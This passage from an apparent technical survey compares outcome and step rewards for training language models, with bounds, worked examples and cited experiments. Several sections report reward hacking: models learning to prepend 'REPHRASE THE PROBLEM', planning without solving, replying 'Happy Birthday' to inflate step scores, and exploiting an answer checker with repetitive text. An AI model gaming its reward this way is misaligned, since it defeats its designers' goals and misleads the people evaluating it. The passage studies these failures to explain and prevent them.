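The cost can become exponential if the label is a yes-or-no judgment. Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both study a learner that sees a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the total reward of the segment. The goal is still to maximise the sum of rewards. If step rewards can be as large as r_max, the lower bound of Liu and colleagues implies that the number of episodes needed is proportional to

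m × exp(H × r_max / m)

With H = 20 and r_max = 1, this factor falls from about 490 million with one label per episode to about 590 with four labels and 54 with twenty. In the analysis, segments of equal length give the best guarantee.

The curve is almost flat at its ends. A trajectory with a total reward of 20 gets a thumbs down about two times in a billion, and one with a total of 19 about six times in a billion, so the learner would almost always see a thumbs up for both. The 0-or-H label on the chain is also a yes-or-no judgment, but its probability changes in proportion to the total, so it makes learning harder by only a power of H. A binary grade is therefore much less harmful if good and slightly worse attempts have clearly different chances of meeting the grader's standard.

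Preference data can have the same problem, as in the bound of Jia and colleagues. Ren and Xie extend OPAC to such data and report the same dependence on H, except for an extra factor that grows like e^(γH), where γ measures how sharply a person's choices respond to differences in total reward. With γ = 1 and H = 20, this factor multiplies the number of trajectories in their guarantee by about 500 million.

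### Sums learned by exploring

A learner that collects its own data has to work out which trajectories are worth trying. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case with a total reward of at most 1. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes. On this scale, Ren and Xie's bound for fixed data grows only as H². The comparable guarantee for exploring with step labels is smaller than that of Chen and colleagues by about a factor of H.

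d measures the complexity of the candidate value and reward functions, and is roughly the number of parameters for a linear class or the logarithm of the number of candidates for a finite one. C is the coverability, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all the policies the learner might use. It depends on the environment and those policies, but not on the dataset. In the additive task with H = 20, no distribution covers every policy better than coin flips do, so C equals the earlier C_sa for coin-flip data. This is 2 if the state is only the step number, and about a million if the state contains all earlier actions, as it does in text.

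Unlike OPAC, which is pessimistic, the algorithm is optimistic. In each round, it picks a critic and a step-reward function together, preferring pairs that predict a high value at the start and fit the data so far. It then runs one episode for each h from 1 to H, following the critic's best actions for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Because the episodes switch policies at different steps, their total rewards help show which part of the new policy earned the reward. Running H episodes per round adds one factor of H to the bound.

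Approximation error enters the guarantee with a large multiplier. If the closest candidate functions are off by up to ε_app at each step, the learned policy can lose an additional

C × H² × ε_app

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With C = 2 and H = 20, the multiplier is 800, so functions accurate to 0.001 could leave a shortfall of 0.8 out of 1. The bound of Singh and Yee gives only 2 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.04 for a greedy agent whose estimates are all within 0.001. That agent already has accurate estimates, whereas here the learner only knows that accurate ones exist among its candidates and has to find them. The multiplier is an upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller. With C at a million, though, the guarantee is useless at any realistic accuracy.

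The problem is simpler if the transitions are deterministic. Each step reward then equals Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s′) exactly, so every candidate critic implies a set of step rewards. The learner can sum these differences along a trajectory and fit the sum to the outcome, so it needs no separate reward model or completeness condition. The bound on the number of episodes rises from H³ to H⁴, but the multiplier on approximation error falls from C × H² to C × H, under a slightly stricter definition of C.

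It might seem easier to fit a reward function to the totals first and then explore as if its step rewards were observed. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail forever, using two candidate reward functions for a two-step task:

| | Step 1, either action | Step 2, action a | Step 2, action b | Total ending in a | Total ending in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
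| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both candidates fit every trajectory that ends in b. If the learner settles on the false rewards, b looks better, so it keeps choosing b and observing 0.39, as it predicted. It never tries a, so more episodes don't help. The loss in this example is only 0.01, but it is permanent. A learner that picks the reward and the critic together would prefer the true rewards, because they fit equally well and predict 0.40. It would then try a, observe 0.40 and discard the false rewards. Fitting the reward first was safe for Jia and colleagues because their data were fixed in advance and covered the relevant actions.

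### Step rewards that cancel in the sum

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task, again with a total reward of at most 1, in which the number of episodes required grows exponentially with d (e^(Ω(d))) under outcome rewards but is only about d²/ε² under step rewards.

The agent first picks a direction in d-dimensional space from a long list, and one direction on the list is the target. The first reward is a constant, plus a bonus for picking the target, plus an amount that rises with how closely the chosen direction points towards it. The second reward is a constant minus that same amount, whatever the agent does next. With step rewards, the agent learns from every attempt how close it came, and it can work out the target from a moderate number of attempts. If it sees only the total, the closeness amount cancels, so every wrong direction gives an average of 2/3 and the target gives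 7/9. The agent can then do little better than try the directions one at a time, and for d = 100 the list can contain about 640 million of them.

This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee, because the coverability C is as large as the number of directions.

The part that cancels is potential-based shaping. The potential is a third of the closeness to the target, and the first step adds it while the second subtracts it. Without it, the first reward would show only whether the agent had hit the target, and step rewards would be no more useful than the outcome. The exponential advantage therefore depends on the hint about closeness in these particular step rewards.

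### All or nothing

For the all-or-nothing task, Ren and Xie consider coin-flip data and a learner that doesn't know which of the two actions is right at each step. They prove that for some version of the task, the expected shortfall after n trajectories is at least

¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

To get this below 1/8 with H = 20, the learner needs at least 262,144 trajectories. Only one of the 2^20 action sequences earns a reward, and a label of 0 rules out only the sequence that the recorded policy tried. If the data include a mark for every action, one trajectory is enough, because the learner can keep the actions marked right and switch the others.

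A weaker step label can lose most of this benefit. Suppose a reviewer marks only the first error, as shaping by V∗ did. The label then contains information about step 20 only if the first 19 actions were right, which happens about once in 500,000 trajectories when actions are chosen by coin flip. From 1,000 such trajectories, the learner can work out roughly the first 10 steps and has to guess the rest. If it can explore, however, it can use the same label to finish within 20 episodes, because it repeats the actions it knows are right and learns at least one more step in each episode.

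The need for exponentially many trajectories also depends on poor data. If the recorded policy is right with probability 0.95 at each step, about 36% of its trajectories succeed. The first success reveals the whole answer, and it takes about three trajectories on average to get one.

Ren and Xie propose two coefficients for judging other ways of combining steps. The first, κ, measures how much more two candidate reward functions can differ at individual steps than in their outcomes. It is the largest ratio of the two differences, each squared and averaged over the data. For the candidates in this task at H = 20, κ would be 1 if the outcome were the sum of the marks, but it is over 10 million for their product. The second, χ, measures a similar loss in the targets used for bootstrapping. With a product, the target is the current step's mark multiplied by the value of the future, so if the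 critic estimates that value as close to zero, a right mark and a wrong mark give nearly the same target. When both coefficients are moderate, a version of OPAC needs only a polynomial number of trajectories, provided the learner is given the rule that combines the steps and the rule fits a Bellman-style recursion.

### What the base model can already do

Training on outcome rewards usually starts from a language model that already does much better than random guessing on many prompts. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) work out how much training is needed, depending on this base model. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response of H tokens, with k possible tokens at each position. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. They study a simplified language model and train only its final linear layer.

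A prompt's likelihood is the probability that the base model writes the correct response. The likelihood quantile Q(ε) is the cutoff between the ε share of prompts with the lowest likelihoods and the rest. Suppose the likelihood is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and one in a billion on the other 10%. Then Q(0.2) is 0.1 and Q(0.05) is one in a billion. To reach a 20% error rate, the learner can ignore the hard prompts, and it needs about 10 samples per prompt to find a correct response on the others. To reach 5%, it has to solve at least half of the hard prompts, and it would need about a billion samples to see one success on any one of them.

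In the basic policy gradient, the reward multiplies the update, so a wrong response changes nothing. The best version that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse keeps sampling responses to a prompt until one succeeds or it has made about 1/Q(ε) attempts. The number of reward queries it needs is roughly

(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. The algorithm mixes in random responses, so the first term never exceeds k^H, the number of possible responses. On prompts outside the base model's support, where it does no better than picking tokens at random, the term reaches that maximum.

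They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every method that can use only outcome rewards and the base model, so no such method can avoid the problem in the worst case. Learning a model of the outcome reward doesn't avoid it either, because even with a perfect copy of the reward, the learner still has to find a response that scores 1. The results of Jia and colleagues on fitting rewards don't cover this search.

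In the worst case, more pretraining leaves Q(ε) as low as k^(−H) until the number of labelled examples reaches about 1/(γ²ε). With somewhat more examples than that, ordinary supervised training achieves an error of ε without reinforcement learning. This worst-case result doesn't rule out that practice on easier prompts helps with harder ones in real tasks.

Two experiments by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu gave results consistent with their theory. On a synthetic task, prompts with a likelihood near zero stayed there under outcome rewards but improved under step rewards. They also compared Qwen3-8B, a post-trained language model, with its base version on a set of maths problems. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile for large ε, but below a certain ε the estimates for both models were zero. The second result is weaker evidence because an estimate of zero from a finite number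 of samples doesn't rule out a very small likelihood, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of outcome rewards from the rest of post-training.

### Losing a good response during training

Training can make the best response very unlikely even when the base model often produces it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-prompt problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can need a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward. The expected reward rises throughout, but early in training probability shifts towards good responses that are not the best. The probability of the best response falls close to zero, and so does the gradient that would raise it again.

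When outcomes are graded, the expected reward can rise while the probability of a correct response falls. This can't happen in a one-prompt task with rewards of only 0 and 1, because the expected reward then equals that probability.

On the same problem, the best of 600 responses sampled from the unchanged base model is optimal at least 99% of the time. A common safeguard in training is a penalty for moving away from the base model, but Huang and colleagues prove that it doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to let the policy improve sufficiently can also let the best response disappear. They show that it helps to measure the penalty from the most recent policy and update this reference repeatedly. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, and the policy still reaches the optimum over many stages.

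### A check after every token

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that step rewards can avoid an exponentially long search. After each token, their reward is 1 if the text so far matches the correct response and 0 otherwise. The learner tries tokens until one earns a 1, then moves to the next position. The amount of search then depends on the token-level likelihood quantile, which is defined like Q(ε) but uses the base model's probability for the least likely token in the correct response, given that all the earlier tokens are right.

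Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens and the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The probability of writing the whole response is about 8 × 10^(−31). With the check, each token takes two attempts on average, so about 200 checks are enough. In the worst case, the first term in the number of reward queries falls from k^H to about Hk, apart from the factor 1/γ² and logarithms. With k = 2 possible tokens and H = 20 positions, it falls from 1,048,576 to about 40.

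This improvement assumes a check that is always right, is available after every token, and lets the learner resume from any text that has passed. Anyone with such a check could use it to build the answer to any prompt token by token, without training a model. Training is useful only for prompts where the check will not be available later.

Most real tasks also have many correct responses, so a checker has to determine whether the text so far can still lead to one of them, rather than just compare it with a single answer. That requires V∗ for every partial response. The theory doesn't include the work of building such a checker or the effect of its mistakes. Even rare mistakes matter in a long response. If the checker in the 100-token example passed 1% of the wrong tokens, only about 37% of the finished responses would be correct.

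## Value estimates used as step rewards

A perfect check after every step would make learning much easier, but designers rarely have one. More often, they can check final answers and have a model that can finish a partial solution. Many engineers create step rewards by running the model repeatedly from each partial solution and using its success rate as the score for the latest step. This costs far less than paying people to mark steps. But the score estimates a value, and an agent can go badly wrong if it adds up values as if they were rewards.

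### Step labels from repeated completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version of the method. A language model writes a step-by-step solution to a maths problem whose answer is known. A second model, the completer, continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step, and trained a process reward model on the hard labels.

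In the terms of reinforcement learning, the soft label estimates Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the completer, s is the solution so far and a is the new step. The hard label estimates something else, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, a step gets a positive hard label about 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight, and almost always with 64.

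Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the labels matched the human judgements. More completions made the labels less accurate, and the researchers attribute this to false positives. This fits the formula, since a completer with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer even from a wrong step.

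### Values and correctness come apart

A step's value depends on which model continues from it, but its correctness doesn't. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a model trained on completions is a value model, even if engineers call it a process reward model. On a hard problem, the completing model may fail every time from a correct step. On an easy one, it may recover from a mistake or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

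To see how much this matters, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from completions, from a larger language model acting as a judge, and from people. They tested each scorer on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, the scorer picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. In ProcessBench, it has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

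| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench, average | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Completion labels were the best for picking answers but the worst for finding mistakes, even with three times as much data as the human labels. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and none of these scorers beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Completion labels can be compared most directly with the judge's labels because both cover the same solutions, while the human labels came from a separate dataset, PRM800K.

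The results by difficulty fit the distinction between value and correctness. GSM8K is easy enough that a completer usually succeeds from a correct step, so value and correctness nearly coincide. On Omni-MATH, which is much harder, the scorer trained on completions accepted only 54% of fully correct solutions, against 95% for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. Completion labels can also mark wrong steps as correct. A scorer trained on the published Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first mistake in only 4% of flawed ones.

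Value labels are weakest on solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. On 521 such solutions, the scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step 4% of the time, and the scorer trained on human labels found it 38% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. This may not matter if the designer only wants right answers, but the labels measure the wrong thing if the designer wants sound proofs.

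Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for how many of the eight completions from a step must succeed for the step to be labeled correct. Stricter thresholds gave worse scorers, probably because they mark more correct steps on hard problems as wrong. It worked better to keep only the solutions for which the completion labels and the judge's labels matched on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

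The meaning of the scores also affects how to combine them. For scorers trained on completions, using the last step's score led to better solutions than using the product or minimum of all the scores, but the product and minimum did better for scorers trained on judge or human labels. This makes sense because a value at the last step already reflects everything before it, so multiplying values from successive steps counts the same chance of success repeatedly.

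### Why summed advantages keep the best policy

A value does not measure how good a step is, but it can still be used to build a reward that leads to the right policy. To do this, the designer has to reward the change in value rather than the value itself.

Take any fixed policy μ, such as the completer, and reward each step with its advantage A^μ(s, a). Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the original reward. The performance-difference lemma, from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, gives the expected sum of these new rewards when the agent follows π:

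E_π[ A^μ(s₁, a₁) + … + A^μ(s_H, a_H) ] = J(π) − J(μ)

The proof takes a few lines. Averaged over the next state, the advantage at step t is

r_t + V^μ(s_{t+1}) − V^μ(s_t)

When we add these step rewards along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping with V^μ as the potential. The value after the last step is 0, so the total is the sum of the original rewards minus the value at the start. Under π, the sum of the original rewards averages J(π) and the starting value averages J(μ), so the expected total is J(π) − J(μ).

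Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the advantages rank all policies exactly as the original reward does. Jia and colleagues use the lemma to show that the advantage function of any policy μ, however bad, is a valid process reward. This includes the advantage function of the coin-flipper from the all-or-nothing task.

### What goes wrong with summed Q-values

Many systems pay the score itself at each step, not the change in the score. Since Q^μ is A^μ plus V^μ, the lemma shows what an agent then maximises:

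E_π[ sum of Q^μ(s_t, a_t) ] = J(π) − J(μ) + E_π[ sum of V^μ(s_t) ]

The last term rewards the agent for every step it spends in a state from which μ would do well, even if the agent never finishes the task.

Suppose a solver has at most five steps. At each step it can answer, which ends the task, or restate the problem. An immediate answer is correct with probability 0.8, and each restatement lowers this by 0.1, perhaps because it uses up space. The policy μ always answers at once.

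| Policy | Chance of success | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Restate once, then answer | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Restate four times, then answer | 0.4 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Restate five times, never answer | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

The advantages give the right order, and each sum is the chance of success minus 0.8, as the lemma requires. The Q-values favor restating four times, which halves the chance of success. They also rank never answering above answering at once. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer doesn't solve the problem, because answering at once then totals 1.6 on average, still less than the 2.2 for never answering.

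Fixing the number of steps doesn't solve it either. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which the agent first moves to state b or state c and then picks a good or a bad action:

| First move | Q^μ of the move | Reward for the good action | Reward for the bad action | Sum of Q^μ if the agent ends with the good action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| To c | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |

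The policy μ always ends with the bad action, so it does better from c than from b. The best policy goes to b and earns 1. An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to c and earns 2/3. If the step rewards are advantages instead, the route through b totals 1 and the route through c totals 2/3, which is the correct order.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) reports a similar failure in a real language model. Across several runs, a model trained on a combination of outcomes and another model's Q-values learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it restated a question about choosing a committee of 4 from 25 people, wrote down the right formula, and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The opening step received a positive reward because the other model could still solve the problem after it, although the step's advantage would have been about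 0.

Using Q-values in training doesn't always cause this failure. If the update compared every possible action in a state, V^μ(s) would cancel because it is the same for all of them. But language model training samples only a few of the possible steps, so it can reinforce a useless step simply because its reward is positive.

### Errors in a learned advantage

In practice the advantages are estimates. Jia and colleagues bound the damage for an agent that trains on an estimated advantage r̂. Up to any error in the optimisation itself, the agent's shortfall from the best policy is at most

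2H × √( C × mean squared error of r̂ )

Here C is the concentrability coefficient, which must cover every policy the agent might adopt. The factor H appears because the reward may be wrong at every step. The factor 2 appears because r̂ may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one.

This requires high accuracy. With H = 20, C = 2 and a total reward of at most 1, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error below 0.0018. A success rate estimated from eight completions has a standard error of up to 0.18. Reaching 0.0018 with completions alone could take about 160,000 before each step and another 160,000 after it. A trained scorer averages out much of this noise over similar steps, so real systems need far fewer completions, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. For text, C is at least the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is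 too weak to be useful.

A designer can avoid the factor of H by learning one value function V̂ and rewarding each step before the last with the change V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t). At the last step, the reward is the true outcome minus V̂ of the state the agent is leaving. However wrong V̂ is, its errors cancel along the trajectory, because this is exact potential-based shaping with V̂ as the potential. The bound of Jia and colleagues is for cases without this cancellation, such as a network that predicts each advantage separately.

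The cancellation also removes the benefit for a learner that adds up all these rewards, as with RUDDER. To learn faster, the learner has to give extra weight to the immediate change in value, and then the errors no longer cancel.

### Paying for progress under another policy

The method of Setlur and colleagues gives the immediate change extra weight. They call the advantage "progress" and measure it under a separate policy μ, the prover. During training, a step of the learner's policy π gets the weight

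Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

The first term comes from outcomes. The second is the prover's advantage at the current step alone, weighted by α. If the agent also added up the prover's later advantages, then by the lemma the second term would reduce to the outcome objective, and including it would change nothing.

The lemma's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this method. In the two-step task of Jia and colleagues, suppose π is already the best policy. Moving to b has weight 1, and moving to c has weight 2/3 + α/2. If α is larger than 2/3, the update pushes the agent away from b, the best move, even though every value in the calculation is exact.

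This makes the choice of prover important. If the prover is π itself, the second term only rescales the outcome update. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every step an advantage near 0. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from each update. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages over the actions π takes, and shrinks if the prover and π tend to rank those actions in opposite orders.

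One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one. Suppose π succeeds with probability 0.1 after one step and 0.2 after another. With K = 4, the gap between these probabilities widens from 0.1 to about 0.25. With K = 32, both steps nearly always lead to success, and the gap falls to 0.03.

In a synthetic test, a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. With the combined reward, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations and was about ten times as sample-efficient as with the outcome reward. The combined reward helped only if the prover was moderately strong. The benefit came from crediting useful steps in responses that failed overall, whereas an outcome reward penalises every step in those responses. Better estimates can't explain the benefit, because the learner had exact values in this test.

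For maths problems, Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict the prover's advantages and used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 points over the starting policies. It was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the outcome-only level about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both learners, although they soon overtook it. Training on outcomes seems to have narrowed the range of solutions. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model did worse after outcome training than the original supervised model.

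### Adding up marks for correctness

Scoring each step for correctness avoids confusing a value estimate with a judgment of the step, but summing these scores is also a problem because it rewards an agent for writing many correct steps, even if they don't help solve the problem. If a correct step scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, a solution with ten correct steps and a wrong final step totals 9.1, while a complete, correct solution in five steps totals only 4.5.

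In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training. In one solution they examine, the opening steps only planned the work and scored well, while the steps that carried out the plan contained errors and scored badly. The update made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model eventually learned to plan without solving anything.

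Their alternative gives a solution the score of its worst step. The return is that score for every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 for later steps. They implement this by reweighting the scores so that nearly all the weight falls on the lowest, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps with this method.

Cheng and colleagues present the minimum as a better way of assigning credit, but using it also changes the objective. If every mark is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so it's the all-or-nothing outcome from the H-step task. The sum is the additive version, except that the agent chooses H. For a proof or a calculation, the all-or-nothing outcome is closer to what most designers want.

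The minimum delayed exploitation of the scorer but didn't prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually raised those scores while its answers got worse. With the minimum, this happened at around training step 270 in the main experiment, when the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores can't reflect that no solution will follow, and a harmless remark contains no error to penalize.

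Subtracting an average score for each step caused a different fault. It penalised solutions with more steps, so the model put everything into one enormous step, which left a step-by-step scorer of little use.

Adding true outcomes, based on known answers to a tenth of the problems, helped the main run with the minimum, which remained stable and gave the best results. But outcome checks can also fail. In a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

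### Outcome and step supervision compared

In early studies, the better form of feedback depended on the objective. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with relatively few labels, while step feedback, or an approximation of it, helped to reduce reasoning errors as well. As Wang, Li and colleagues recount, that study found little difference between outcome and process reward models on GSM8K, but Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that process reward models were clearly better on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Both studies used step labels from paid annotators, so the step-supervised scorers had information that the outcome-supervised ones lacked.

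Later comparisons hold different things equal:

| Comparison | Outcome supervision | Step supervision | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues, training Mistral-7B with PPO | 81.8% on GSM8K, 31.3% on MATH | 84.1% and 33.0% | Starting model, questions, source of labels (known answers) | Computation: eight completions per step |
| Setlur and colleagues, training Gemma 2B and 9B | Baseline | More than 7 points higher | Starting models, source of labels (known answers) | Computation: completions to train the verifier; weight on immediate progress |
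| Cheng and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% average | 49.3%, or 53.3% with both | Starting model, problems, number of training steps | Labels: human marks for steps, known answers for outcomes; sum replaced by minimum; learning rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, choosing among eight solutions with a 72B scorer | 68.9% | 69.3% | Size of scorer, candidate solutions | Training data and labels |

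All four measure success by the final answer. By that measure, the 72-billion-parameter scorers were almost equal, but on ProcessBench the step-trained scorer got 78.3 and the outcome-trained one got 38.9.

The result of Wang, Li and colleagues is surprising because they reward each step with the predicted score at its end, which can favor the wrong policy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model and a very low learning rate may have kept the model from exploiting this reward. For outcome rewards, they also used a learned scorer, although they could have computed exact rewards from the known answers. A comparison with exact outcome rewards might have shown a smaller gain or none.

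In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the combined reward's lead comes almost entirely from one of the five tests, a set of competition problems called AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 45.3% for outcomes alone, 45.4% for step scores alone and 46.0% for the combination. On two other base models, the combination beat outcomes alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and those leads don't depend on AMC23. The step-score runs needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test. But the reported results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show that the runs using only step scores later collapsed.

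Concern about such collapses has influenced practice. Cheng and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that learned from rule-based checks of its answers, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They also cite the developers on the danger that a model will learn to exploit a neural network that supplies its rewards.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference, in a task small enough to analyse mathematically. A one-layer transformer writes a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. The outcome reward is 1 for reaching the target by a valid path. The step reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every move between unconnected nodes. Under Q-learning, which bootstraps, the model trained with the outcome reward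 wrote almost no correct paths, even for the training pairs. With the step reward, it was as accurate as a policy-gradient method on the training pairs and significantly more accurate on new pairs.

They explain the failure by assuming that the model's predictions depend only on the current node and the target, which their experiments support. Under this assumption, the outcome reward gives the same value to every move that doesn't go straight to the target. The underlying problem seems to be that the state doesn't record mistakes. An invalid move ruins the path but leaves the agent at an ordinary node, as in the all-or-nothing task without the flag for an earlier slip. The step reward makes the flag unnecessary because it penalizes each invalid move immediately.

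The two versions use the same graph and starting model but different labels. The step reward includes a label for every move, and the outcome reward reduces those labels to a single yes or no. Switching to a policy-gradient method, which doesn't bootstrap, also removed the failure in training. That method reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs with the outcome reward alone.

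## Choosing each step of a text by an approximate value

The value estimates in the previous section changed how a model learned. Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and use the estimates while it writes, to make promising next steps more likely. The model then cannot learn to exploit the estimates, but small errors in them can still build up over a long text.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse this kind of guided generation. A base model writes a text y of H tokens with probability p(y), and the finished text gets an outcome score τ(y) of zero or more. The goal is to sample from the base model's distribution, reweighted by the score:

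π*(y) = p(y) × τ(y) / (a constant)

If the score is 1 for a correct text and 0 for a wrong one, the target contains only correct texts, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. If the score is exp(r/β) for some reward r, the target is the policy that maximizes the reward minus a β-weighted penalty for moving away from the base model. A sampler that always produces the same correct text does not match the target, because it lacks the target's variety.

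### Whole texts or single tokens

Outcome-level rejection sampling draws a complete text from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to its score, and otherwise starts again. It needs no value estimates, and the accepted texts follow the target exactly. The number of attempts it needs grows with the largest ratio of π*(y) to p(y), the trajectory coverage coefficient from earlier. In the all-or-nothing task with a coin-flipping base model, this coefficient is 2^H, so H = 20 takes about a million attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that has only the base model and the outcome score needs on the order of this many evaluations.

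Action-level rejection sampling chooses one token at a time. Let V(s) be the average outcome score when the base model continues from the partial text s, and let sa be that text with token a added. The sampler chooses a with probability proportional to p(a|s) × V(sa). If the values are exact, this probability is

p(a|s) × V(sa) / V(s)

When we multiply these probabilities along a text, the intermediate values cancel and leave the target probability, p(y) × τ(y) divided by the value of the empty text. The number of proposals needed is roughly H times the largest ratio between the target's and the base model's probabilities for a single next token. In the coin-flip task that ratio is 2, so about 40 proposals are enough, instead of a million attempts.

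In that task, a correct first token has a value of about two millionths and a wrong one has a value of 0. The sampler depends on the ratio of these values, so the small difference between them isn't a problem if they are exact, although it was for a learner that compared Q-values. The effect of an error therefore depends on its size relative to the value.

Always keeping the partial texts with the highest values is a poor substitute for sampling. Suppose that a 20-token text of 0s and 1s always scores 1/512 if it starts with 1. If it starts with 0, it scores 1 when its last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Texts starting with 0 then average only 1/1,024 when the remaining tokens are random. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts, therefore discards all those starting with 0 unless that number is more than 512. A sampler that follows the target starts with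 0 a third of the time and then scores 1, so its average score is at least 1/3.

### How a small error builds up

Rohatgi and colleagues use a language of three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, to show what goes wrong with approximate values. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a text scores 1 if it contains no *c*. The exact value of a partial text with k letters to go is (2/3)^k if it contains no *c* yet, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last letter is *a*, and exact otherwise.

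Under the target distribution, a and b are equally likely. Under action-level sampling, a has probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is about 0.524 for ε = 0.1. A text of 100 letters then contains about 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a shift of about half the standard deviation of 5. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is about 0.024 for a single letter and 0.19 for 100 letters.

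In general, the distance in this example is of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the constant factor is about 0.2, and the distance at 10,000 letters is about 0.98. The sampler never picks c, so every text is correct and a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the probabilities of individual texts can be badly wrong. For example, a text of 100 b's appears about 1/130 as often as it should.

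The cause is the same as for a bootstrapped critic. With an estimate V̂, the sampler divides by the average estimate one token later, not by V̂(s), so the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Each partial text s along the way leaves behind the factor

V̂(s) / (average of V̂(sa) over the base model's next tokens)

This is a Bellman residual written as a ratio. Here the factor is about 1.05 after an "a" and 0.95 after a "b", and the sampler multiplies together one such factor for nearly every letter.

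### A signal that arrives one step late

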